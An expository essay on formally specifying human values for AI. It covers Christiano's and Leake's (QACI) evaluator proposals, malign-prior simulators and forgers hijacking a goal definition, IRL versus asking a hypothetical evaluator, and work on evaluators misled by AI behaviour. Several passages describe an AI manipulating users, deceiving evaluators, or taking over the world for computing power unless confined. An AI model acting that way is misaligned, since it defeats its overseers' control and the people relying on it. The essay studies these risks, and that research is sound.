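Christiano hoped that an AI as intelligent as we are could draw at least the conclusions about Ana that we can. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, challenged this with a small change to the definition. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Computing the hash from the file is easy, but finding the file from the hash is practically impossible. Suppose the researchers give the AI only a hash of Ana's brain data, long enough that no other data could share it by accident. They then begin the definition with an instruction to search all possible files until one matches.

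The definition still refers to Ana, because a search with unlimited time would recover her data. We can still be confident that she would object to torture, but an AI that has only the formula and can't break the hash can't reach that conclusion. Wei Dai argued that people may believe things about the definition that the AI can't derive from it, so we can't assume the AI will avoid whatever we expect Ana to reject. He thought the same problem was likely with the original brain data, given the computing power a first AI might have.

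Christiano answered that the AI could recognise that people predict other people well, and then copy their methods or ask them. Wei Dai asked what question the AI would pose, and how anyone would answer it, given that nobody knows how to define "torture" formally.

His doubts about asking look weaker now that language models can discuss torture without a formal definition of it. But the hash example raises a problem that a better understanding of people doesn't solve. We are confident about the hashed definition because we know where the hash came from, which is a fact about the physical world. An AI can use that fact only if it lets evidence about the world affect its beliefs about pure mathematics. Christiano called this step "sketchy". He expected a suitable decision theory to allow it, but said it needed more thought.

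### A universe plus an address

All of this assumes that the short programs that reproduce the recording describe Ana, but they may not. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists several kinds of program that would predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, another the whole Earth, and another the entire universe.

The last of these may well be the shortest. A description of Ana's brain on its own has to include her memories and habits, which might take billions of bits. The laws of physics and the state of the early universe may be much simpler. Suppose a program needs 2,000 bits to describe them and another 500 for an address that specifies where and when Ana's keyboard is in the resulting universe and how to read it. (Five hundred bits can single out one of about 10¹⁵⁰ possibilities.) The program doesn't need to list Ana's memories,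 because it produces them by running history until she exists. These figures are illustrative, but if they are roughly right, the 2,500-bit program will receive almost all the weight.

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already discussed this problem for universes that are deterministic and have a short description. If physics involves chance, the address also has to specify how some chance events turned out, which could make it much longer.

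The universe program reproduces the recording perfectly, but problems arise with messages that Ana never received. If a program simulates only her brain, nothing but the new message can reach her. The universe program has to run history up to the experiment, put the new message on the screen, and simulate the entire world from there. A colleague may walk in, the building may catch fire, or somebody may push Ana aside and type the answers. The program outputs whatever is typed on that keyboard, so anyone who controls her surroundings can control the answers.

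Researchers could reduce the risk from intruders by locking the room, posting guards outside and keeping the session short, but these precautions would not work against someone who was simulating everything, including the room and the guards.

### Simulators who choose the answers

The universal prior covers every universe that a program can describe. Some of these may contain intelligent beings with far more computing power than we have, and they may learn that an AI somewhere will act on whatever "Ana" says. They could simulate her session and write her keystrokes in a particular place in their own universe. After the recorded part ended, they would continue with their own answers.

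A program that describes their universe and points to that place reproduces the recording as well as the honest program does. It may also be shorter, because the simulators can choose a place that is very easy to describe, while the honest program has to specify the location of an ordinary keyboard. If their program takes 2,490 bits and the honest one takes 2,500, theirs gets about a thousand times the weight, and the simulators control what the defined Ana says. A longer recording wouldn't expose them, because they would copy that too.

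Christiano made a general version of this argument in 2016, suggesting that the universal prior might be "malign" for anyone who relies on it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* lists several replies, including one by Charlie Steiner, who accepts the conclusion but says it isn't a big deal. The post's author says the argument never made sense to them.

A lot must be true for the argument to hold. The simulators must exist in a universe with a short description, care about ours, and guess which of countless experiments is worth hijacking, and the program needs extra bits to single out that experiment. But the proposal would need some reason to think that the honest program is shorter. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either program's length, which is worrying because the AI will treat the result as its only goal.

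Remote agents might also influence the simulation of the real Ana without replacing her. In the discussion under *an argument against indirect normativity*, the concern is that someone who spends a very long time thinking about powerful agents elsewhere may work out that one of them is threatening her and give in to the threat. One participant agreed that this was a weakness of the approach.

### Asking what a file would have contained

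Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the alignment organisation Orthogonal, first proposed the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) in 2022, a scheme that deliberately uses a universe plus an address. In 2023 Leake explained it in a dialogue between characters from the Japanese animated series *Evangelion*. QACI started from Kosoy's PreDCA, which looks for the user among the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. Leake wanted to be surer of finding the right human, and not a nearby fly or the process of evolution, so QACI looks for computer files, which are much more definite things to search for than agents.

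With Ana as the user, it would work as follows:

1. A computer generates a random file, perhaps several gigabytes long, and Ana looks at it immediately.
2. If the file looks random, as it will in reality, she does nothing more. If it contains a readable question, she has about a week to think, and then saves her answer in a second file with a special signature.
3. After the week is over, someone starts the AI. Its goal refers to what the second file would have contained if the first had contained a certain question.

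An AI that asked Ana questions in a chat window would have a reason to manipulate her into giving convenient answers. QACI avoids this because her week ends before the AI starts. The programmers also fix the opening question in advance, for instance as "return a good scoring of actions". Ana's answer should be a mathematical expression that gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the AI looks for the action that scores highest. In the simplest version, the AI outputs this action and stops. Leake suggests the action could be a command for a Linux computer, and expects it to build and start a better AI.

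Ana has very little time in a week to work out how an AI should act, but she can answer with another question to herself and include her notes. The next hypothetical Ana starts from the same Monday morning, reads the notes and continues. The notes can also include a calculation too large for any real computer, and the definition inserts the true result into the next question. This gives her much the same powers as the unlimited computer in Christiano's proposal, but she doesn't have to spend centuries alone. The risk of drift is now in her notes rather than her mind, because a strange but persuasive idea could pass from one week to the next.

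A lorry might hit Ana on her way to work during one of the weeks. To guard against losing that week's answer, she can send the same question to many copies of herself and have later copies compare the answers.

Any Ana who opens the file and finds a question will know that she is almost certainly hypothetical. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the chance that a random file of that size contains a given message is 1 in 2 to the power of eight billion. Leake accepts that this discovery could upset people, especially if they suddenly have access to unlimited mathematics. But Leake thinks some people understand the situation well enough to carry on sensibly, and claims to be one of them.

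### Finding the file and replacing it

The AI's goal has to be a piece of mathematics, so it can't refer to "the file on Ana's laptop". In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson set out how to find a file in a universe from the file's contents alone, and what it means to replace that file.

Suppose the whole universe at one moment is the row of digits 4719026638, and Ana's file contains 902. One program splits the universe into the file and everything else:

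4719026638 → 902 and 471\_\_\_6638

A second program recombines the two parts. If we give it 555 in place of 902, it returns 4715556638, a universe in which only the file's contents have changed. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the idea, calls the splitting function a "carver".

A program could ignore the universe and just print 902. To rule this out, the first program must also work on the altered universe. Given 4715556638, it must return 555, so a program that always prints 902 would fail. For a universe like ours, a program that meets this requirement must encode when and where the laptop exists and how the particles in the laptop's memory represent bits.

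Many pairs of programs will pass this test, so Leake and Persson give each a weight. A pair gets more weight if it is short, runs quickly, and produces altered universes that share a lot of history with the original. Information that the two programs share counts towards their length only once. One location for the file might end up with 40% of the weight, a second with 25%, and various others with the rest.

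The answer is found by starting from a universe with the new question in place, following the laws of physics forward, and locating the second file. Nothing else changes at the moment of replacement, so Ana still has all her memories and the same cup of coffee beside her. The question must be exactly as long as the random file, so a short question must be padded with many zeros.

The altered universe may even be real. If the computer used quantum randomness and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, every possible file appears in some branch of the universe. Replacing the file would then amount to moving to a branch where the computer produced that question.

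The random file's contents alone might not be enough to pick out the right universe, so Leake and Persson add two more large pieces of data. The researchers create the first before the random file and the second after it, but before the AI starts. These could include a copy of Wikipedia, a language model, the AI's own code and an explanation of the plan. Both pieces help the AI work out which universe it is in, and the second also requires the question to come before it.

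### Accidents and adversaries

The AI won't be sure where the files are, so it takes a weighted average of the scores over all the locations. Leake distinguishes two ways for a location to be wrong. In a *naive* mislocation, the programs pick out something irrelevant that happens to match. In an *adversarial* one, somebody has arranged for them to find a forgery.

Suppose half the weight is on the real Ana, who gives watering the plant a score of 0.9, leaving it 0.2, and smashing it 0. If the other half is on meaningless matches whose scores average 0.5 for every action, the totals are

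| Action | Other half is noise | Other half is a forger |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Leave it | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Smash it | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With noise, the AI still waters the plant. In the last column, the other half of the weight goes to a forger who scores smashing the plant at 1 and everything else at 0, so the AI smashes the plant.

Leake hopes that noise will usually cancel out in this way. This seems plausible for a choice between three actions, but the AI would search through an enormous number of them. If a few meaningless matches carried most of the remaining weight, the AI might find a peculiar action that they all scored highly. However, the answer file must contain valid mathematics and the right signature, which should eliminate most accidental matches.

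Leake considers forgeries the harder problem. The possible forgers include superintelligent aliens, other AIs on Earth, and AIs that people create in one of Ana's hypothetical weeks. Any of them could fill its part of the universe with copies of the files, each with an answer that served its own goals. Leake and Persson have several defences:

- The definition uses only the earliest matching files after the question, because Ana will probably save her answer before a forger can produce one.
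- It requires Ana's answer to come before the AI's launch. This prevents the AI from making its own job easier by writing forgeries later.
- Each answer carries a signature, which a special function computes from the answer. The function must be cheap enough for people to run but too slow for the programs that locate the file, since such a program could otherwise make up a signed answer instead of finding one. Leake and Persson suggest a function that only a quantum computer could calculate, with the AI confined to ordinary computers.
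- Instead of simply averaging the scores, the AI could use a bargaining rule that gives less influence to anyone who makes threats.

The rule about the earliest file sensibly guards against forgers who arrive later, but it offers less protection within the interval. Putting a question in the file changes what Ana does that week, and in some of the altered worlds someone might launch a dangerous AI before she finishes. Leake lists this as an unsolved problem. Another arises under the many-worlds interpretation. If every possible file exists in some branch, aliens may be able to produce every file Ana could have generated, including the right one, by generating files at random. Leake doesn't know whether this would let them capture the search, and asks for help from someone who understands physics better.

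Christiano's simulators threaten this approach in much the same way as they threatened his own definition. Random data make Ana's file easy to recognise, but they don't prevent a powerful agent from copying it.

### What the formal version leaves open

Leake and Persson wrote that their formal version had most of the critical details in place. It consists of definitions, with no proof that most of the weight would fall on the real Ana and no experiment on a smaller case. Several components, including the signature function, are described only by what they should do. Leake acknowledges having had no serious training in mathematics before starting on QACI, and doing the work because hardly anyone else would. A running index of the project, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, has separate headings for posts on locating files, the formal goal, and how such an AI would run over time.

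Even a perfect definition would need an AI that tried to satisfy it. QACI assumes that someone can build an AI that does its best at a mathematical problem and cares about nothing else. Leake acknowledges that such an AI would take over the world for its computing power if it could, because its goal doesn't include caring about the world it is in. The plan therefore requires people to confine the AI so tightly that it can affect the world only through the action it outputs. The dialogue deliberately leaves out how to build the AI, on the grounds that publishing a method would be dangerous.

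Leake answers the objection that nobody could calculate the history of a universe by saying that an AI only has to make good guesses. People can guess what a friend is thinking about without simulating the friend's atoms, and an AI could ask people for help. Christiano gave the same reply to Wei Dai, and it faces the same difficulty about using evidence from the world to answer a mathematical question. However, Leake's AI has more information to work with than the AI in Christiano's proposal, because it receives an explanation of the plan and a large part of the internet along with the formula.

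A commenter on Leake's dialogue pointed out that an AI under all these constraints would probably have to be strongly superintelligent to be useful. They preferred a system that starts working gradually, so that people can increase its abilities only as far as they need. In the one-shot form of QACI, the AI takes a single action, which will probably be to launch another AI.

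## Observed human and human evaluator compared

Suppose Ana is ill and has to use a clinic's terminal to choose between two treatments. An injection cures 90% of patients and a course of tablets cures 60%. The leaflet on the screen lists relapse rates, 10% for the injection and 40% for the tablets. Ana mistakes these for cure rates and picks the tablets. A cure is worth 10 to her and she doesn't mind injections, so she has picked the worse treatment by her own standards.

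An IRL learner must attribute the tap on the screen to Ana, not to a nurse. It also needs a model of how she read the leaflet. Let d be how much she dislikes injections. If the learner assumes that she understood the figures and chose optimally, the tablets, worth 6, must be at least as good to her as the injection, worth 9 − d. It infers that d is at least 3, and may steer her away from injections for years. If its model accounts for her misreading the leaflet, it compares 4 for the tablets with 1 − d for the injection and infers only that d is at least −3, so she may dislike injections, not care, or even slightly like them.

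Usually the learner won't know whether Ana misread. Suppose one patient in 20 misreads, and one in 50 dislikes injections enough to take the tablets anyway. Then 6.9% of patients pick the tablets, and the chance that Ana is one of those who dislike injections is 2/6.9, or 29%. If only one patient in 200 misreads, the chance is 80%. The learner can't tell from Ana's choice which rate is right.

Under the evaluator approach, the designers ask what Ana would say after reading the leaflet again, instead of why she chose the tablets. They have to specify what "reading again" involves, and different versions may give different answers. If the hypothetical Ana just sees the same screen, she may make the same mistake. If a doctor goes through the figures with her, the doctor's manner may sway her. If the record of Ana ends after she has chosen, she may defend her choice out of pride.

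| | Observing Ana's choices | Asking what Ana would say |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must locate | Ana, what she saw, and which taps were hers | A record of Ana, and the place where her answer appears |
| Assumptions about rationality | How she reads, and how her beliefs and wants lead to a choice | That she would notice her mistake and answer sincerely |
| Counterfactuals | How she would choose if she wanted or believed something else | What she would say in a situation that may never happen |
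| What an optimising machine could corrupt | The leaflet, the terminal, and Ana's wants | The record, or whatever works out her answer |

The evaluator approach has less to locate, because it needs only one good record of the human, while IRL has to identify who took each action it learns from. But a mistake about the record does more harm. If one tap in fifty was a nurse's, the IRL estimate shifts a little, whereas if the record is of the nurse, the evaluator approach uses the wrong person's standard entirely.

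Both approaches also have to extrapolate beyond what Ana has done. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what past behaviour alone can reveal about an agent's behaviour in new environments, assuming that a world model guides the agent. Their paper is about AI systems, but a learner with data only on Ana's choices presumably faces similar limits when it predicts her second reading, which is a reason to scan her brain as well as record her typing.

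Corruption is a risk if the clinic's AI earns credit for giving patients whatever they choose and tablets are easier to supply, because the AI then has a reason to keep the leaflet confusing. If its goal refers instead to a record made before anyone switched it on, it gains nothing by confusing the real Ana. The remaining danger is forgery, as in QACI.

### Whether a rough description is enough

*Human Minds are Fragile*, a forum post, argues that describing a brain faithfully may be at least as hard as teaching a machine the right concepts. Very little tampering can transform a person's moral intuitions, so a slightly wrong simulation of Ana might have quite different values.

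Christiano replied that this fragility should make a person easier to specify. If small errors in a simulation produce noticeably wrong behaviour, a recording of the real person quickly rules out the bad simulations. This works only for errors that affect the recorded behaviour. An error that changed only how Ana responds to a stranger in pain could go undetected even with a long recording of her at the clinic's terminal.

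He also argued more generally that designers shouldn't try to capture values in the description of a mind at all. A weak description only has to support an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want" and lead the AI to ask people when the time comes. This is persuasive in the clinic, because almost any rough simulation of Ana, even one that would misread the leaflet again, would agree that someone should check with her before starting treatment. But the AI then depends on the real Ana's answers, and it may control the screen she is looking at.

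### Kosoy's case for inferring values

Years before proposing PreDCA, Kosoy defended the other approach in a discussion with Christiano and the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. Kosoy wanted to define mathematically what it means for a physical agent to have certain values, then use that definition to infer a person's values from observations of them. Taylor doubted that this would work, because the procedure has to model human imperfections and nobody can check its conclusions about what a person really values. A prediction that Ana will pick the tablets this afternoon, by contrast, is easy to check by waiting to see what she picks.

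Kosoy answered with a thought experiment about cooperative aliens with unfamiliar values and biases. If thousands of brilliant people studied them for generations, they would probably come to understand what the aliens valued. If so, a method exists, and it should be possible to formalise it, much as Solomonoff formalised the discovery of physical laws. The researchers probably would succeed, but surely in part by asking the aliens what they regretted and why, so the example supports asking people at least as much as watching them.

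Another of Kosoy's examples is close to Ana's case. A patient thinks it 90% likely that homeopathy works, and then sees a trial that favoured conventional medicine. With no time to think, the patient doesn't connect the trial to the choice and takes the homeopathic pill, but with more time sees that the trial settles the matter and takes the conventional one. A wish for whichever pill works explains both choices, even if hurried choices are much more common. Kosoy concluded that good inference would recover what people want on reflection, without anyone designing a setting for that reflection.

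The same method could work for Ana if the learner had also seen her read leaflets carefully. But the method relies on the normative assumption that her errors come from too little thought. Kosoy acknowledged that fitting a person's wants and starting beliefs together might overfit, and had no conclusive argument that it wouldn't.

Christiano asked what the method would infer about a committee. Kosoy showed that if the members always reach an efficient compromise, meaning that no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another, the committee acts as if maximising a weighted average of their wants. Christiano replied that this assumes away the difficulty, because almost no real committee is efficient. To find the right compromise, the learner would have to work out what the members would agree on after more discussion, which is what the evaluator approach does. A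 single person can also resemble a committee, as when part of Ana wants the cure and part of her is afraid of needles.

They also disagreed about which goal a machine could pursue in practice. Kosoy objected that Christiano's definition involves a simulation far too large to run, so the AI would have no examples of right answers to learn from. Kosoy proposed instead training the AI on simulated agents whose wants the programmers had chosen. Christiano answered that the AI would have to be unable to tell these agents from people, and he expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could build them. Both objections seem sound. Christiano pointed out that an AI might still make useful guesses about a goal it can't calculate, but Kosoy thought that people can do this only for very special kinds of goals.

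### A human model inside the predictor

The evaluator approach's definition contains no term for what Ana wants, but a machine may still need a human model to work out her answer, as Taylor suggests in notes on a conversation with Nate Soares. The machine could simulate Ana physically, but this would take far too much computation. It would take less to work out what she is aiming for, plan towards that goal, and predict that she will do something similar.

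If such a predictor has concluded from Ana's first choice that she hates injections, it will predict that she picks the tablets again after rereading, so the evaluator approach gives the same wrong answer as IRL. Taylor worried about a predictor that was good at planning but mediocre at identifying goals. It might do well on ordinary choices but occasionally output a competent plan for the wrong goal.

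Another participant thought that a predictor wouldn't need built-in planning, any more than a weather model needs a built-in theory of weather, since neural networks can learn such things from data. Taylor accepted that planning could emerge in training without anyone understanding it, but this was part of her concern, and she wasn't fully convinced by the argument. She and Soares agreed that predictions have the advantage that they can be tested. This helps with Ana's second reading, because the clinic can show some patients the leaflet again and see what they do, but not with Christiano's hypothetical century of reflection.

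### Objections to handing the question over

Mitchell Porter, a commenter on LessWrong, thought that simulating people would only postpone the work. He summarised the plan as two imaginary functions, one that makes a model of a researcher and another that asks the model to solve the problem. He argued that anyone trying to build an AI friendly to worms would begin by studying how worms make decisions, and he wanted researchers to do the same for people. They would explain how humans decide, idealise that process by its own standards, and build the result into an AI. He also expected non-human AI to arrive before anyone could simulate a human brain.

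One commenter replied that a machine needs only good guesses, as Christiano and Leake also argued. The commenter would welcome a workable approach to the direct problem but said that nobody had one. Porter's programme runs into the problem that Christiano had called "easy", because to idealise Ana's decisions someone has to say which were mistakes. Postponing that question is useful if the person who eventually answers it is in a better position to do so. Ana clearly would be if she had more time to read a leaflet, but it is less clear that a simulated researcher would be when deciding what the whole world should be like.

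Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, questioned any system that examines one part of the world and then acts on all of it. Nobody would expect even a sophisticated method to show how to look after a rainforest by studying one person's toe, and studying a rabbit seems little better. Flint asked why a human brain should be different, and how the right information would have got into it. He felt that his own intentions had developed through his encounters with the world, so nobody could have found them by examining his younger self.

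Whether Ana should accept an injection may depend on a conversation she hasn't yet had with her doctor, which is a problem for both approaches. IRL would find only what she wants now. The evaluator approach could simulate a conversation, but only one its designers had thought to allow for. One commenter responded that any solution ultimately leaves the question to humans, because humans build the AI. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why a model of one human at one moment should be enough.

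### When the evaluator misunderstands

A second reading helps only if Ana then understands the leaflet. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study what happens when evaluators don't understand what they are judging. They describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A learner that accounts for what the evaluators believed can treat their feedback as praise for grasping.

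In the formal version, everything that happened is a trajectory ξ, and the evaluator sees an observation o. The evaluator cares about certain features ω and gives each a value R(ω). Let λ(ξ, ω) be how strongly a feature is really present, and ε(o, ω) how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Then

true value: G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)

rating: G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

The learner knows λ, ε and the ratings, and has to find G.

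Suppose the clinic asks Ana to rate both treatments, and she has still misread the leaflet. The features are the chance of a cure and whether the treatment involves an injection.

| | Really | As Ana believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | (0.6, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 4 |
| Injection | (0.9, 1) | (0.1, 1) | 1 |

A learner given her beliefs solves 0.4h = 4 and 0.1h + n = 1, where h is the value of a cure and n is the value of having an injection, apart from any cure. It gets the correct values, h = 10 and n = 0. The true value of choosing the injection is 9 and the true value of choosing the tablets is 6, so it recommends the injection. A learner that assumes she read the leaflet correctly uses the first column. It gets h ≈ 6.7 and n = −5, infers that she hates injections, and recommends the tablets.

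Ana's mistaken ratings are enough here because the real treatments can be written as combinations of the treatments she imagined. The real injection, (0.9, 1), equals twice the tablets as she imagined them plus the injection as she imagined it, so its true value is 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can always recover G when every possible trajectory can be written as such a combination.

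More generally, write Λ for the map from feature values to true values, E for the map from feature values to ratings, and V for the space of feature values that the learner considers possible. The remaining ambiguity is

Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here ker(E) contains every change to the feature values that leaves all the ratings the same, and Λ maps each of those changes to its effect on the true values. If none of them affects the true values, the ambiguity is zero and Lang and Forré call the model *complete*. Assumptions about what people want can shrink V and so remove some ambiguity.

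Their example of an incomplete model involves a person who rates blocks of computer code. One block contains a security flaw, but the evaluator doesn't notice it or see a flaw in any other block. The ratings would be the same whether the evaluator hated security flaws or loved them, so a learner could end up rewarding flaws. Adding a block whose flaw the evaluator notices fixes this, even though the evaluator still misses the first flaw. Suppose working code is worth 2 and a flaw −10. The evaluator rates the block with the missed flaw 2 and the block with the noticed flaw −8. A learner that knows which flaw the evaluator missed can infer the −10 and correct the first rating to −8. A learner that assumes the evaluator noticed both flaws has two conflicting ratings for the same features, and the best compromise values a flaw at only −5.

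These evaluators are real people giving ratings, whereas Christiano's and Leake's are hypothetical people with time to investigate. More time reduces the need to model the evaluator's beliefs only if the evaluator uses it to discover the mistake. Otherwise the learner still needs the part of a human model that describes what the evaluator believed. It does not necessarily need a theory of how the evaluator makes choices, because Lang and Forré's main results assume that evaluators rate exactly according to their beliefs and values.

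### Using a model that is only good enough

Nobody can list all the features that a person cares about, let alone what the person believes about each. An earlier paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), shows that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. It also reports tests with a simulated evaluator who saw only part of what happened. In three of four cases, a learner that allowed for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy, but ordinary RLHF didn't. In the fourth, the learner did no better than ordinary RLHF because some ambiguity remained.

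Lang and Forré propose a different relaxation called *covering*. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. A covering model may use many more features than the person does, as long as it can express the person's. It may also leave more ambiguity. But if it covers the true model and is complete, any feature values that fit the ratings give the correct G, so the learner does not need to identify the person's own features.

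They suggest building such a model from a large AI model, whose internal activity would serve as the list of features. A second version of the AI model would represent what the evaluator understands. The learner would find the weights that best predict the ratings from the second version's activity, then apply the same weights to the first version's activity to calculate true values. There are three suggestions for making the second version:

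- If the evaluator simply lacks information, show the AI model only what the evaluator saw.
- Tell the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator.
- Use a copy from earlier in training, which may have the same blind spots as a person.

Lang and Forré haven't tested any of this, and they describe matching the person's understanding as the most speculative part. An instruction might change what the AI model writes without changing its internal activity. The theory also assumes that values add up across features and that the covering is exact, and it requires the evaluator to notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. The second suggestion also has difficulty with Ana's case, because 19 patients in 20 read the leaflet correctly. An AI model that thinks like a typical patient will do the same, and will misinterpret Ana's ratings.
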